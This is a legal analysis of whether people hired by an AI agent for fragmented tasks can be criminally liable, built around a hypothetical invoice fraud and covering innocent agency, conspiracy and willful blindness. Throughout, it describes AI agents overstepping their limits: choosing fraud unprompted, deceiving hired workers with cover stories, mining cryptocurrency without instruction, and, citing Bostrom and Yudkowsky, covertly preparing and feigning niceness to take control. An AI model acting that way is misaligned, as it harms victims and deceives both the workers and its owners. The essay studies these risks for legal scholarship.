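# Criminal liability of people who unknowingly carry out parts of an AI-directed plan

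## The problem and the mental states that criminal law asks about

An AI agent is a program that plans and carries out a series of steps toward a goal with little supervision, which can include hiring people. With access to money and an online marketplace, an agent can post small jobs, answer questions about them and pay on completion. If the jobs together amount to a crime, the people who did them have helped to bring it about, perhaps without knowing it. Criminal law mostly punishes people for acting with a particular state of mind, so whether these workers or anyone else involved can be held liable depends heavily on what each of them knew.

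In a hypothetical case, the owner of a small business gives an AI agent a budget and tells it to raise money. The agent turns to invoice fraud, billing a manufacturer for goods that nobody supplied, and the manufacturer pays $180,000. During the scheme, the agent hires five people, none of whom knows that the others exist.

| | Task | The agent's explanation | Red flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Registers a company and becomes its director in name only | An investor abroad needs a local director for the paperwork | She has the title and no control, has never met the owner and can't say what the company sells |
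| Ben | Receives $180,000 in his own bank account and forwards it, less a 5% fee ($9,000) | A trading firm is waiting for its new account to open | A company's money is passing through a stranger's personal account, the fee is enormous for a few minutes' work, and the agent wants him to hurry and not to discuss the transfer with his bank |
| Chloe | Keeps other people's laptops running at home | Remote staff need machines in this country | She has never met the laptops' owners, and somebody she can't see is operating them |
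| Dev | Photographs a firm's reception area | A design company is collecting pictures of office interiors | Almost none: any visitor can see the room |
| Eli | Delivers a sealed envelope | It contains signed contracts | Almost none: couriers carry sealed envelopes all day |

A red flag is a feature of a task that would make a reasonable person suspect wrongdoing. Ben sees several. Dev and Eli see almost none, and they probably wouldn't have found more if they had been more curious. All five people are contributors, meaning that each carries out one task in a plan, whatever they know about it. An unwitting contributor neither knows nor suspects that the plan is criminal. Dev and Eli are almost certainly unwitting. Ben may or may not be, because the table lists what he saw but not what he knew or suspected.

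In an AI-directed plan, an AI system chooses the steps and assigns them, whether or not a human intends the result. Task fragmentation means dividing the work so that no worker sees the whole plan. An agent may do this without aiming to deceive anyone, since breaking a goal into small jobs is also a normal way to get work done through a marketplace.

### The act and the mental state

For most offences, a prosecutor must prove a wrongful act (actus reus) and a culpable mental state (mens rea). *Artificial Guilt?*, Just Security's guide to AI and criminal liability for practising lawyers, gives the usual reason for requiring both: punishment can take away a person's liberty or even life, so society mostly reserves it for people who did the forbidden thing deliberately.

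All five contributors acted in the legal sense, because they moved voluntarily. But registering a company and photographing a lobby are lawful, and these acts belong to a fraud only because of their place in a plan. A prosecutor therefore has two routes. One is primary liability, where the contributor's own conduct fits the definition of an offence. Ben is the most exposed here, since moving the proceeds of crime can be an offence in itself. The other is secondary liability, for helping with somebody else's offence, and it is the only route that looks at all available against Eli. It is also harder to prove. According to Just Security, aiding and abetting in American law generally requires an affirmative act done with the purpose of seeing the crime succeed, and knowledge alone is not enough.

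The clearest vocabulary for the mental part of a crime comes from section 2.02 of the *Model Penal Code*. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, practitioners and professors, wrote the Code as a template for legislatures, and it has no legal force of its own. Section 2.02 defines four terms to replace older words such as "maliciously" and "wickedly", which never had a fixed meaning, according to H2O's *MPC culpability definitions*, a note in an open casebook for law students. The Code has been influential, though not everywhere, and *Stated Culpability Requirements* (England, 2022) reviews the law of twenty-five American states whose culpability provisions show its influence. Federal statutes and English law often use other words, but the same distinctions recur in them.

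Section 2.02 applies the mental state requirement to each material element of an offence separately. Suppose an offence consists of transferring money that comes from a crime. Ben transfers the money on purpose, but the prosecutor must also prove his state of mind about the money's origin. Similarly, Eli knows that he is delivering an envelope, but that does not show whether he knows what the envelope is for.

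A person acts purposely toward a result when his conscious object is to bring it about. If Ben takes the job because he has a grudge against the manufacturer and wants it to lose its money, he acts purposely toward that loss.

Knowledge requires less. A person needs only to be aware of the relevant circumstance or, where the offence concerns a result, aware that the result is practically certain. Suppose the manufacturer's bookkeeper reaches Ben before he forwards the money and shows him that the bill was false. Ben believes her but sends the money on anyway, because he wants his $9,000. He has no wish to hurt the manufacturer and would have been just as happy with an honest job, but he knows that the bill was false. Under the Code, awareness of a high probability that a fact exists also counts as knowledge, unless the person actually believes that it does not exist. Many courts reach a similar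 result through willful blindness. H2O's *United States v. Hale and Willful Blindness* gives the example of a courier who deliberately avoids concluding that the briefcase he carries contains drugs.

Recklessness and negligence can involve the same risk, but they differ in whether the person is aware of it. Ben's banking app might show him a notice that jobs like his are sometimes a cover for fraud. If he reads it, thinks it could well be true of this job, and forwards the money anyway, he is reckless, because he has consciously disregarded a substantial and unjustifiable risk. If he swipes the notice away unread and never thinks of fraud, he is at most negligent, meaning that he should have been aware of the risk but wasn't. Under the Code, both require a "gross deviation" from how a law-abiding or reasonable person would have behaved, so the everyday carelessness that might lose somebody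 a civil lawsuit is not enough for criminal negligence.

Strict liability drops the mental requirement for at least one element of the offence. In many places, for example, a driver with a faulty speedometer who sincerely believes she is under the limit is still guilty of speeding. The American Law Institute's section 2.05 allows strict liability only for "violations", the least serious grade of offence, and for offences in other statutes where the legislature plainly meant to impose it. The New Hampshire General Court's *General Requirements of Culpability*, an enacted version of the same scheme, requires one of the four mental states for murder, felonies and misdemeanors, but none for violations.

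These levels are ranked, and proof of a higher one always satisfies a requirement for a lower one. When a statute names no mental state, the Code requires at least recklessness by default, so a legislature that wants to punish mere negligence has to say so. This default matters in the case of the five contributors because it protects Ben if he never thought about fraud, however foolish he was, unless the statute provides otherwise.

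Red flags are evidence of what Ben in fact noticed, since a jury may doubt that anyone could look at that row of the table and suspect nothing. They also help to set the standard for what he ought to have noticed, which is all that negligence requires. Ana and Chloe had fewer red flags, and a court could reasonably decide either way about them. Dev and Eli had almost nothing to notice, so neither of them disregarded a risk, and a careful person in their position would also have done the job. Lowering the required mental state from knowledge to recklessness, or from recklessness to negligence, may make more people like Ben and Ana liable, but only strict liability would make Dev and Eli liable, and they had no fair chance of avoiding the offence.

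Under section 2.04 of the Code, a mistake is a defence if it negates the mental state that the offence requires, and Eli's belief that he is carrying contracts would usually do that. A mistake about the law normally isn't a defence, so Ben can't usually avoid liability by saying that he understood where the money came from but didn't know that forwarding it was illegal. A cover story also gives a contributor much less protection if what it describes is itself a crime. If Ben believes that he is helping a businessman hide income from the tax office, and that would itself be an offence, the Code denies him the full defence and instead reduces the grade of his conviction to that of the offence he thought he was committing.

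### Plans with and without a guilty human

The analysis so far does not depend on who was behind the agent, which the example left partly open. Discussions of AI crime often treat two quite different cases as one.

In one version, the business owner wants the fraud. He tells the agent to bill companies for goods that don't exist and to hide this from the people it hires. In the other, he types "raise money", goes on holiday, and returns to find that the agent has committed what looks like a fraud in his name. The five contributors cannot tell which version they are in, because they get the same messages, do the same tasks and see the same warning signs in both.

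*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) considers one user who intends no crime and one who does. In the first scenario, a user tells an AI agent to "make me lots of money", and the agent sets up an illegal pyramid scheme, hiring people through the freelance marketplace Fiverr to establish a company, arrange its finances and organise meetings. The user is shocked when he finds out. Krook finds no liability for the user, who intended no crime, for the developer, who did not foresee one, or for the AI agent. The liability of the hired people depends on what they knew. In the second scenario, the user sets out to rob a bank and has the AI agent hire people to rent a van, drive it and teach him to pick locks. Krook calls this case "straightforward". The user is liable as an accessory or a conspirator even if he never touches the van, and his chat logs may help to prove it. Just Security takes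 the same view of the criminal user, whose guilt depends on his own act and intent, as it would if he had used a human accomplice. He is not necessarily protected by the fact that most of the people he used knew nothing, because courts have long convicted people who commit crimes through innocent agents.

So the first version of the invoice fraud has a guilty human at the top, and task fragmentation shields the workers but not him. The second version is harder because the most obvious culprit is the agent, which chose the fraud, wrote the invoices and recruited the staff. No legal system yet treats an AI as a person whom a court can convict. The Code's definition of "person" covers only natural persons and, where relevant, corporations and unincorporated associations. According to Krook, current law regards an AI as software or property, without the capacity to act or to have a guilty mind.

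Courts regularly convict companies, which have no minds, but they have traditionally done so by attributing a person's crime to the company. In *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad Co. v. United States*, a 1909 Supreme Court decision that Just Security discusses, the railroad was criminally liable for the illegal acts of an employee who acted within the scope of his job and partly for the company's benefit. The hard version of the invoice fraud has no such human wrongdoer. Just Security leaves open whether an AI could one day be criminally liable itself.

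The lack of a guilty human also complicates the liability of people lower in the chain. Secondary liability means helping with a crime, and there may be no crime to help with if fraud requires an intention to defraud and nobody had one. Suppose Ben works out what is going on. If the owner is a fraudster, Ben has assisted the owner's fraud. If the owner is innocent, a prosecutor may have to argue that Ben committed the fraud himself, or that money taken by a machine's deception counts as criminal proceeds. Krook maintains that a hired person can be guilty even when the law cannot hold whoever assigned the task liable. That may well be right, but in the innocent-agent cases he discusses, a guilty person is behind the act and an innocent one carries it out. Those cases don't settle Ben's liability when he knows the truth and no human above him intends a crime.

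The hard case is narrower than it may look, for two reasons. First, an innocent owner here means one who did not intend the crime, and he may still be at fault. If he had watched the agent invent invoices the month before and let it carry on, he was arguably reckless, and the ladder of mental states applies to him as much as to Ben. Second, an owner whom nobody can find may be guilty. Krook rightly treats a user who hides behind a false identity as a separate scenario, because the difficulty there is finding the user and proving guilt. One uncomfortable side effect he notes is that if the hired workers are the only identifiable humans, the police have a strong incentive to find a way of holding them responsible.

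It is still hard to say how likely either version is in practice. Krook's example of the version with a guilty human is the hackers whom the AI company Anthropic identified in November 2025, who used its Claude model against about thirty targets and succeeded in a few cases. His example of the other version is a training run at the Chinese company Alibaba, in which an agent began to mine cryptocurrency without being prompted to. Neither episode, as he describes it, involved hired people. The episodes show that agents can do much of the work of a crime and can begin illegal-looking conduct without instructions, but the idea that they would combine this with paid human labour is an extrapolation.

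This extrapolation is old by the standards of the field. Yudkowsky (2008), in a chapter of the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, imagined an AI with no body of its own that orders specially made materials from laboratories and uses payment, threats or a false story to get someone on the internet to receive the parcels and follow instructions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) described the abilities that such a plan would require. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, lists social manipulation and earning money among the "superpowers" that could help an AI take control, and describes a stage of covert preparation in which the AI pretends to be nice. Both writers had in mind systems far more capable than any human, and outcomes in which no court would be left to try anybody, but much simpler systems can raise the legal problem. Krook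 argues that a relatively simple agent with a credit card and a login for a freelance site can already hire people for physical tasks, and a marketplace called RentAHuman now exists for AI agents to do this.

Writers on the subject call the result a responsibility gap, a harm for which no person can properly be held responsible. Krook traces the term to a 2004 article by Andreas Matthias about machines whose behaviour their makers cannot predict. Just Security describes a similar case, with real victims and "no obvious person to punish", but says it is not advocating wider criminal liability as the remedy.

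In the hard version of the example, the manufacturer has lost $180,000. The owner asked for money and had no reason to expect fraud, and the agent cannot stand trial. Can anyone be punished if Ana, Ben, Chloe, Dev and Eli each lacked the mental state required for the relevant offence?

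## The view that splitting up the tasks leaves nobody to punish

Krook's answer is that a court may find nobody to punish. He gets there in four steps, and the invoice fraud with the innocent owner fits them well:

1. Each task is lawful taken alone.
2. No contributor has the mens rea for a crime, because each of them sees one task and hears an innocent explanation for it.
3. The AI agent, which does have the whole plan, is not a legal person, so no court can try it.
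4. The user and the developer neither intended the crime nor foresaw it.

If all four hold, something that looks exactly like a fraud has happened, but no one has committed fraud. The argument is persuasive largely because the second step has become so easy. A human organiser who wants five helpers to stay ignorant must invent five cover stories, remember them and keep the helpers apart. He may well need a trusted assistant, whom the police can arrest. An AI agent can do all of this alone, and it may keep people ignorant without aiming to, simply by posting small jobs.

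Krook makes the boldest version of this claim in a forum post, *The threat of AI crimes are under appreciated*. He writes that people who work for an AI "will be protected from prosecution" and that hundreds of crimes for which no one is responsible will lead to "a complete failure of our legal system". Others share the underlying worry. Peterson and Nolette, in *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* (scienter means guilty knowledge), cite a 2024 article by Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, who warned that people who use AI programs might escape liability if it depends on intention.

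The four steps are not equally strong. Few people would dispute the third as a description of current law. The first is doubtful for Ben, who forwarded the money. It also matters less than it seems to, because the lawfulness of an act is no defence for someone who does it to help a crime. An innocuous task protects the worker mainly because he learns very little from it. The fourth step is true by assumption in Krook's cases, which leaves open how often it would be true in practice. The argument therefore depends heavily on the second step, which Krook supports with the doctrine of innocent agency.

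### Innocent agents and the person behind them

An innocent agent is a person whom someone else uses to commit a crime but who can't be guilty of it himself. Usually he doesn't know what he is doing, but he may instead be a young child or legally insane. Krook quotes the criminal lawyer Glanville Williams, who wrote that the law treats such a person "as a puppet" and the one who set him in motion as the perpetrator.

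The older of Krook's two main cases is *Saunders and Archer*. Saunders poisoned an apple and gave it to his wife. She ate some and handed the rest to their child, who died. The wife was not guilty of murder, because she did not know about the poison. Saunders was guilty, although he never handed the child anything. The wife resembles Eli with his envelope, but only loosely, because Saunders gave her the apple to eat and had not chosen her as a way of reaching the child.

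*Cogan and Leak* (1975) is closer. Leak persuaded Cogan to have intercourse with Leak's wife. Leak knew that she did not consent, but Cogan believed that she did. The Court of Appeal held that Cogan's belief was an answer to the charge of rape, but that Leak was still guilty. The wife had been raped, whatever Cogan believed, and Leak had brought this about with the required intention. According to the judgment, as quoted in the case summary *Regina v Cogan and Another*, Leak "was using him as a means to procure a criminal purpose".

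A jury convicted Cogan, and he was cleared only on appeal, although Krook says that he was not charged. According to Quimbee's *Regina v. Cogan and Leak*, a summary for law students, he lost at trial because his belief was unreasonable. The Court of Appeal then applied *R v Morgan*, a House of Lords decision from the same year, under which an honest belief was enough for an acquittal even if it was unreasonable.

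The correction matters for people like Ben and Ana. Cogan was prosecuted, and innocent agency protected him only from conviction, after a trial and an appeal about what he had believed. Krook's forum post claims it would protect workers from prosecution. Cogan's protection also depended on the mental state that the offence required at the time. England has since abolished the *Morgan* test, according to a journal article listed under *R v Cogan* on vLex, and a man with Cogan's unreasonable belief could not count on the same result today. An unwitting contributor is safe if the prosecutor must prove knowledge, but may not be if the legislature has set a lower requirement.

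A larger limitation is that the doctrine requires a guilty person behind the innocent ones. Leak was guilty because he had a guilty mind himself, and the court could attribute Cogan's act to him. If the business owner wants the invoice fraud, he is in Leak's position, and Dev and Eli's ignorance doesn't help him. If the owner only typed "raise money", the AI agent is in Leak's position. The court can still find Dev and Eli innocent, but it has no guilty person to whom it can attribute their acts.

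Task fragmentation therefore can't produce the gap by itself, because the gap also needs a crime that no human chose.

### Krook's count of twenty outcomes

Krook works through five scenarios to see how often this happens, considering the same four parties in each. The first two are the pyramid scheme, which he attributes to a misaligned agent, and the bank robbery, which the user wanted. In the third, nobody can identify the user. In the fourth, several users with no chain of command instruct one agent, and each may know only part of what the others want. In the fifth, agents recruit further agents, which hire people in separate branches, like the cells of a terrorist organisation. Agents that are individually safe may be unsafe in such a network, and the crime may be many steps away from anything a human typed.

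These are his conclusions about who is liable:

| Scenario | User | AI agent | Developer | Contributor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned agent | No | No | No | Depends on knowledge |
| Criminal user | Yes | No | Possibly, for criminal negligence | Depends on knowledge or willful ignorance |
| Unknown user | No | No | Unlikely | Depends on knowledge |
| Group of users | Depends on intent | No | Unlikely | Depends on knowledge or willful ignorance |
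| Many agents | Depends on intent | No | Very unlikely | Depends on knowledge |

Krook counts one outcome of clear liability, ten in which someone would be liable given the right knowledge, intent or negligence, and nine with no liability. He concludes that there is "a clear responsibility gap". A recount gives one yes, eight unconditional noes, eight conditional answers, two "unlikely" and one "very unlikely". This matches his totals only if "unlikely" counts as conditional and "very unlikely" counts as no liability, and he doesn't explain why he would treat them differently.

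The more serious problem is that he counts pairings of one party with one scenario, not crimes, so nine out of twenty doesn't mean that nearly half of all AI-directed crimes would go unpunished. Scoring an ordinary robbery the same way would give one yes, for the robber, and three noes, for the clerk who rented him a van, the company that made the van, and the van itself. Nobody would call that a responsibility gap, because the robber can be punished.

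Five of the nine "no" answers in Krook's table are for the AI agent itself, which gets a "no" in every row. Of the other four, two are for the user and the developer in the first scenario, one is for the developer in the fifth, and one is for the unknown user, who poses the same problem as any unidentified offender.

In all five scenarios in Krook's tables, the contributor could be liable, depending on the facts, so no scenario rules out liability altogether. Under the tables, nobody is liable when the people above the agent are innocent and every contributor is unwitting. The people above the agent are always innocent in the first scenario and may be in the last two.

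Splitting a plan among more people can make the second condition harder to meet, because more people might notice something. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the five people in the invoice fraud has an independent 20% chance of learning enough to be liable. The chance that none of them does is about 33%. With ten people and the same individual chance, it drops to about 11%. To keep it at 33% with ten people, each person's chance of learning enough would have to fall from 20% to about 11%. The real chances are unknown and surely not independent, but it is wrong to assume that a more fragmented plan always has fewer guilty participants.

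Krook's view has some merit, however. If Ben turns out to have known, a court may be able to convict him of handling the money, but that would not convict anyone of designing the fraud, and Ben's $9,000 fee is a small part of the $180,000 loss. In a scheme that did much worse harm, the only contributor who knew anything might be a minor figure who knew little, and convicting him would not look like justice for the whole scheme.

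The boundary between the first two scenarios is also less clear than it looks in the table. A commenter on Krook's forum post points out that people who give an agent a vague goal may have strong incentives to create plausible deniability, and Krook replies that he expects vague prompts to be the main scenario. A user who types "make me lots of money" and hopes for something illegal leaves the same chat log as one who hopes for a good investment. The user who hoped for something illegal may well be guilty in law, but a prosecutor has to be able to tell the two users apart.

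### Two other ways to a conviction

Prosecutors have other doctrines for crimes with several participants, including one for plans that go further than a participant wanted. Suppose the user sends an agent to organise a robbery, and a man the agent hires seriously injures a guard. Krook says the user's liability for the injury depends on whether the user foresaw it as a "possible" outcome, citing the 1985 decision *Chan Wing-siu v The Queen*. Under that rule, a person who joined in one crime and foresaw that his partner might commit another was also guilty of the second, whether or not he intended it.

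This is no longer English law. In *R v Jogee*, the UK Supreme Court (2016) held unanimously that *Chan Wing-siu* was wrong. Guildhall Chambers' *Ruling on Joint Enterprise* (2016) summarises the mistake as treating foresight as equivalent to an intention to assist, when it is only evidence of one. The prosecutor now has to prove that the participant intended to assist or encourage the crime. Krook states this test correctly earlier in his paper, so the two passages conflict. He also seems to return to the old test when he discusses groups, where he makes each user answerable for "foreseeable harms by others".

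The correction helps Krook's thesis a little. A user who only foresaw that his agent's recruits might go too far is harder to convict of the larger crime than Krook suggests. So is a contributor who suspected that a job might be helping somebody's crime but did not intend to help. Such people may still be convicted, because a jury can infer intention from foresight and a lesser offence may fit. After the Supreme Court allowed Jogee's appeal against his murder conviction, it asked for submissions on whether he should be retried for murder or convicted of manslaughter instead, according to UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2016).

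The other doctrine is conspiracy, which seems the natural charge for a plan carried out by many people. The crime is the agreement, so a prosecutor can bring the charge before anyone acts on it. Krook's example is *R v Jackson* (1985), in which the defendants agreed to shoot a friend in the leg if a court convicted him of burglary, hoping to get him a lighter sentence. They were guilty of conspiring to pervert the course of justice.

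But an agreement needs at least two parties, a rule Krook takes from section 1 of the Criminal Law Act 1977, which governs conspiracy in England and Wales. Suppose the agent tells Ben that the invoices are false and offers him the fee anyway, and Ben accepts. In everyday speech they have agreed to commit a crime, but in law Ben has agreed with nobody, because the agent is software. He can't have conspired with the owner, who knows nothing about it, or with Ana and the others, whom he has never heard of. If he found Ana and they decided to carry on together, there would be an agreement between two people, but this is unlikely when the agent keeps its workers apart.

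The same difficulty also helps a guilty owner. Krook says that a user who wants a crime committed is liable as an accessory or for conspiracy, but if every contributor is unwitting, this user has no human co-conspirator. That hardly matters once the fraud has happened, because he is guilty through his innocent agents, but it matters a good deal if the police reach him while he and the AI agent are still planning. He would already be guilty of conspiracy if he had a human partner, whereas without one he may have to get considerably further before he is guilty of an attempt.

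Krook cites no decision on whether software can be the second party, and a legislature could presumably provide that it can. Such a reform would cover people who knowingly agree to a crime, such as the guilty owner and this version of Ben. The gap would remain, however, because Dev and Eli have not agreed to commit a crime with anyone.

### Whether the gap is a fault in the law

Andreas Matthias's 2004 article on the responsibility gap concerns manufacturers, who are at the top of the chain. As Krook summarises it, we hold manufacturers responsible for their products because they control what they make. An unpredictable machine weakens that control, so society must either ban the machine or accept that nobody is responsible for some of what it does. Krook adds the "problem of many hands" from business ethics, in which so many people contribute to a bad result that no one person is clearly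 to blame. An AI-directed plan with unwitting contributors combines the two problems, because there is no guilty organiser and each contributor does and knows too little to take the blame instead.

The most careful account of the resulting cases is by two legal scholars. Nerantzi and Sartor (2024), in *‘Hard AI Crime’*, use that phrase for conduct by an AI that would be a crime if a human did it, where no human is criminally responsible under current rules. They give four conditions:

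- The AI chooses its own means to a goal it has been given.
- No human takes part in those choices.
- The people who made, sold or used the AI neither intended the crime nor could reasonably have foreseen it.
- Where an offence depends on a purpose, the AI acted for that purpose.

Their running example is a trading program told to maximise profit. It learns to place large orders that it will cancel before anyone can accept them, which misleads other traders and moves the price. This is called spoofing, which is a crime when a human does it on purpose. Navinder Sarao's spoofing, which contributed to the 2010 "flash crash" of American stock markets, was not a hard AI crime, because he had chosen the strategy his software carried out and investigators could trace the spoofing to him.

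Unlike the trading example, in which nobody is hired, the invoice fraud has contributors who might have known about the crime. If Ben knew enough to be guilty of the fraud, it would not be a hard AI crime, because a culpable human would have taken part. Hiring people therefore makes the category of hard AI crimes smaller than it would be if agents did everything themselves, although Krook presents hiring as making the gap worse. He is right that it lets software commit physical crimes, but it also introduces potential defendants and witnesses who can describe what the agent told them.

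Krook regards a crime without a culprit as unjust to the victim and as a reason to reform the criminal law. Nerantzi and Sartor disagree. They argue that if nobody was culpable, nobody has escaped a deserved punishment, and the absence of a conviction is "no failure of criminal law". The event may be a tragedy, or a wrong for which somebody owes compensation. Their argument seems right about Dev and Eli. Neither did anything blameworthy, so convicting them would be a poor remedy for the manufacturer.

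This view is less obviously right about the agent's owner. Nerantzi and Sartor report that some scholars think anyone who deploys an agent he knows to be unpredictable is at fault for doing so, even if he couldn't have predicted the particular crime. The usual reply is that society accepts some risks for the sake of the benefits, as it does with cars. Nerantzi and Sartor leave this dispute open and look for a way around it.

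They worry that if nobody can be punished and the crime earns more than any damages would cost, nothing deters an agent from committing it. They propose a separate system of sanctions on the AI itself. It would apply to agents that choose actions by expected utility, which means scoring each possible outcome, weighting each score by the outcome's probability and adding up the results. The agent need not feel shame or fear prison, because the prospect of a sanction would lower the expected utility of committing the crime.

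In their worked example, honest trading earns the agent 2 units. Manipulation earns 10 if undetected and 8 if detected, because detection damages the agent's reputation. The chance of detection is 20%, so the expected value of manipulation is 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 10 = 9.6, and the agent manipulates. A sanction of 100 on detection changes the detected outcome to −92. The expected value of manipulation then falls to 0.2 × (−92) + 0.8 × 10 = −10.4, and the agent trades honestly.

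The result depends on the chance of detection. With the same sanction and a 5% chance, manipulation is worth 0.05 × (−92) + 0.95 × 10 = 4.9, which again beats honest trading. Honest trading becomes the better choice only when the chance is above about 8%. The sanction may therefore fail to deter plans that use hired people, since a scheme split into harmless-looking errands may be much harder to detect than a burst of cancelled orders on an exchange. A larger sanction could make up the difference, but Nerantzi and Sartor don't want it to grow without limit, because the system may accuse the wrong agent and because an act that is normally criminal is sometimes justified, for example in an emergency.

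Krook rejects punishing AI agents, partly because a user can open a new chat and start again with a fresh copy. This is a good objection to punishing an agent afterwards, but a weaker one to a penalty that every copy takes into account before acting, provided that somebody builds the penalty into every copy. Nerantzi and Sartor's proposal also assumes an agent with an explicit utility function to which a penalty can be added, and it isn't clear that the agents now available for hiring people on a marketplace work this way. Nerantzi and Sartor accept that an agent could instead be built to treat the law as a fixed constraint. They prefer sanctions because a single mechanism can handle both crimes, which the law is meant to prevent altogether, and breaches of contract, where it may be acceptable to break the agreement and pay.

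Whichever design is better, a human has to install it. A project description on the *AI Crime* page of the Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law treats AI agents as actors that can be deterred but not blamed. It concludes that the only candidates for punishment are the humans who fail to build in such a mechanism or who delegate carelessly. On this approach, Dev and Eli would not be prosecuted, but the owner who typed "raise money" and went on holiday might have to explain in court what he knew about the agent he left in charge.

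## The view that willful blindness already reaches many contributors

The reply to Krook begins with his own table, which makes a contributor liable for willful ignorance as well as for knowledge in two of its five scenarios. Nothing about the other three rules out such liability. Many courts treat a person who suspects the truth and deliberately avoids confirming it as if he knew it. If they are right, Krook is too quick to say that contributors lack mens rea because each of them hears an innocent explanation. The explanation protects only those who believed it, and someone who stands to earn $9,000 for a few minutes' work may choose not to question it.

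Criminals hid their plans from their helpers long before AI agents existed, and courts have for more than 150 years dealt with helpers who deliberately avoided learning what they were involved in.

### From naval copper to deep fryers

Accounts of willful blindness usually start with *R v Sleep* (1861), an English case about copper that bore the Crown's mark for naval stores. Sleep had the copper, but the judges quashed his conviction because the jury had found neither that he knew of the mark nor that he had willfully abstained from finding out. Their wording implied that willful abstention would have been enough to convict. English courts had firmly accepted this by the end of the century, according to the short history in the US Supreme Court's *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S. A.* (2011). American judges took up the idea too, and in 1882 a federal judge in New Jersey told a jury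 that it was a "great misapprehension" to think that a man could close his eyes to every source of information and then plead ignorance.

The leading American opinion on willful blindness is *United States v. Jewell* (1976), which Judge Browning wrote for the majority of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Jewell and a friend were in a bar in Tijuana when a stranger who called himself Ray offered to sell them marijuana. They declined. Ray then offered $100 to anyone who would drive a car to Los Angeles. The friend refused because it "didn't sound right", but Jewell accepted. He suspected something illegal was in the car, so he looked in the glove box, under the front seat and in the trunk. He noticed an empty space in the trunk that he couldn't explain, but looked no further. He later told a federal agent that he had found nothing and assumed the people at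 the border wouldn't either. Border officers found 110 pounds of marijuana in a secret compartment between the trunk and the rear seat.

The offences required Jewell to have acted "knowingly". The trial judge told the jury that it could convict him even if he was not actually aware of the marijuana, provided that his ignorance was entirely the result of a conscious purpose to avoid learning the truth. The jury convicted, and Browning upheld the instruction. He argued that deliberate ignorance is as blameworthy as knowledge, and that people ordinarily say they "know" things they are less than certain of. He also thought that many people who carry drugs could truthfully testify that they had no positive knowledge of their load. If only positive knowledge counted, deliberate ignorance would be a defence and traffickers "would make the most of it".

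Fifty years before Krook, Browning described much the same difficulty with human organisers. His solution was to widen what counts as knowledge, so that keeping a courier ignorant no longer guaranteed the courier's acquittal. But Jewell's case was easy for the court because Ray had offered to sell him marijuana and, minutes later, offered him a car to drive across the border. An AI agent with a plausible cover story need not give its workers any such clue.

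*Global-Tech* set the modern test in a dispute about kitchen equipment. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, bought a rival's deep fryer, copied all but its cosmetic features, and hired a lawyer to check whether its own version infringed any patents. It didn't tell him about the copying. He missed the rival's patent and gave Pentalpha the all-clear. The rival sued Pentalpha for inducing its American customers to infringe the patent, which Pentalpha could do only if it knew that they were infringing. Eight of the nine justices held that willful blindness could satisfy this requirement, and they found two elements on which the lower courts appeared to agree:

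1. The defendant must himself believe "that there is a high probability that a fact exists".
2. He must "take deliberate actions to avoid learning of that fact".

The justices meant both elements to exclude recklessness. The court below had accepted "deliberate indifference" to a known risk. The Supreme Court rejected that standard because a known risk may fall well short of a high probability, and because a person can be indifferent without trying to stay ignorant. The Court still found Pentalpha willfully blind, since the justices could think of no reason for keeping the lawyer uninformed except to be able to deny knowledge later.

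*Global-Tech* was a civil case, but several federal appeals courts have since used its definition in criminal ones. In *The Willful Blindness Doctrine*, the legal scholar Simons found fewer state decisions that endorse the doctrine, and North Carolina rejects it. The claim that existing law is adequate is therefore strongest for federal crimes.

### The same Ben under two tests

Section 2.02(7) of the Model Penal Code, which counts awareness of a high probability as knowledge, looks similar but leads to different results because it does not require the person to have avoided learning the truth. Courts often call this rule the Code's version of willful blindness. Simons considers that label highly misleading, because the rule is a definition of knowledge and lacks the avoidance that gives the doctrine its name.

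To see the difference, suppose Ben, who forwarded the $180,000, does the same job but thinks differently about it. The offense requires him to know that the money comes from a crime.

| What Ben thinks and does | Under *Global-Tech* | Under the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Thinks the money is very probably criminal, and ignores calls from his bank so that nobody can tell him | Treated as knowing | Knows |
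| Thinks the same, gets no calls, asks nobody and forwards the money | Disputed | Knows |
| Thinks there is a one-in-five chance, and ignores the calls | At most reckless | At most reckless |
| Never thinks of crime | At most negligent | At most negligent |

In the second row, the Code's test is harsher. In the third, Ben took steps to avoid learning the fact, but he satisfies neither test because he didn't think the fact was likely enough.

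Courts almost never say how likely a fact must be to count as a "high probability". Simons is nearly certain that the drafters of the Code meant above 50%, since they used "substantial" for the lower risk that recklessness requires, but he doubts that most courts realise this. If a jury takes 20% to be a high probability, the third row changes and many more contributors become liable.

The Code's exception for people who actually believe the innocent version is hard to make sense of. If Ben thinks there is a 70% chance of crime, it is hard to see how he could also believe that there was none. If he puts the chance at 40%, he could believe that, but then the exception treats him differently from somebody with the same suspicion who never settled on a belief. Simons doubts that it makes sense to punish only one of them. Still, many judges do give the exception to juries, and it may help a worker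 who was given a convincing cover story more than any other sentence in the instruction.

### Whether it is enough not to ask

Most contributors who have doubts will probably do the job, take the money and not ask questions. They won't change their route or hide facts from a lawyer. For AI-directed plans, the most important dispute in the doctrine is whether doing the job without asking counts as a deliberate action to avoid learning the truth.

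Posner (1990), writing for the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, thought in *United States v. Giovanetti* that failing to investigate usually isn't willful blindness. A landlord named Janis had let a house to an acquaintance from an illegal gambling business, which used it to take bets by telephone. The house was just off the road Janis took to work, and prosecutors pointed out that he could easily have driven past to check. The trial judge had given the jury an "ostrich instruction", the American term for an instruction on willful blindness. Posner held that this was an error because Janis, though he had shown no curiosity, had done nothing to avoid learning the truth. It would have been different if the house had been on his usual road and he had taken another one for fear of what he might see.

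Posner also wrote the opinion in the case closest to Ben's, *United States v. Roberto Macias* (Posner 2015). Macias had moved a drug cartel's money from the United States to Mexico for generous pay. He testified that his recruiter had told him the money came from smuggling migrants, a trade Macias had once worked in, and that he never asked further. A jury convicted him of conspiring to distribute cocaine, and the judge sentenced him to 25 years. The Seventh Circuit reversed the conviction and ordered a new trial because no evidence supported the ostrich instruction on willful blindness. Macias had no duty to ask where the money came from, and his job didn't require him to know. He would have been willfully blind if somebody had offered to tell him what the gang smuggled and he had replied "I don't want to know."

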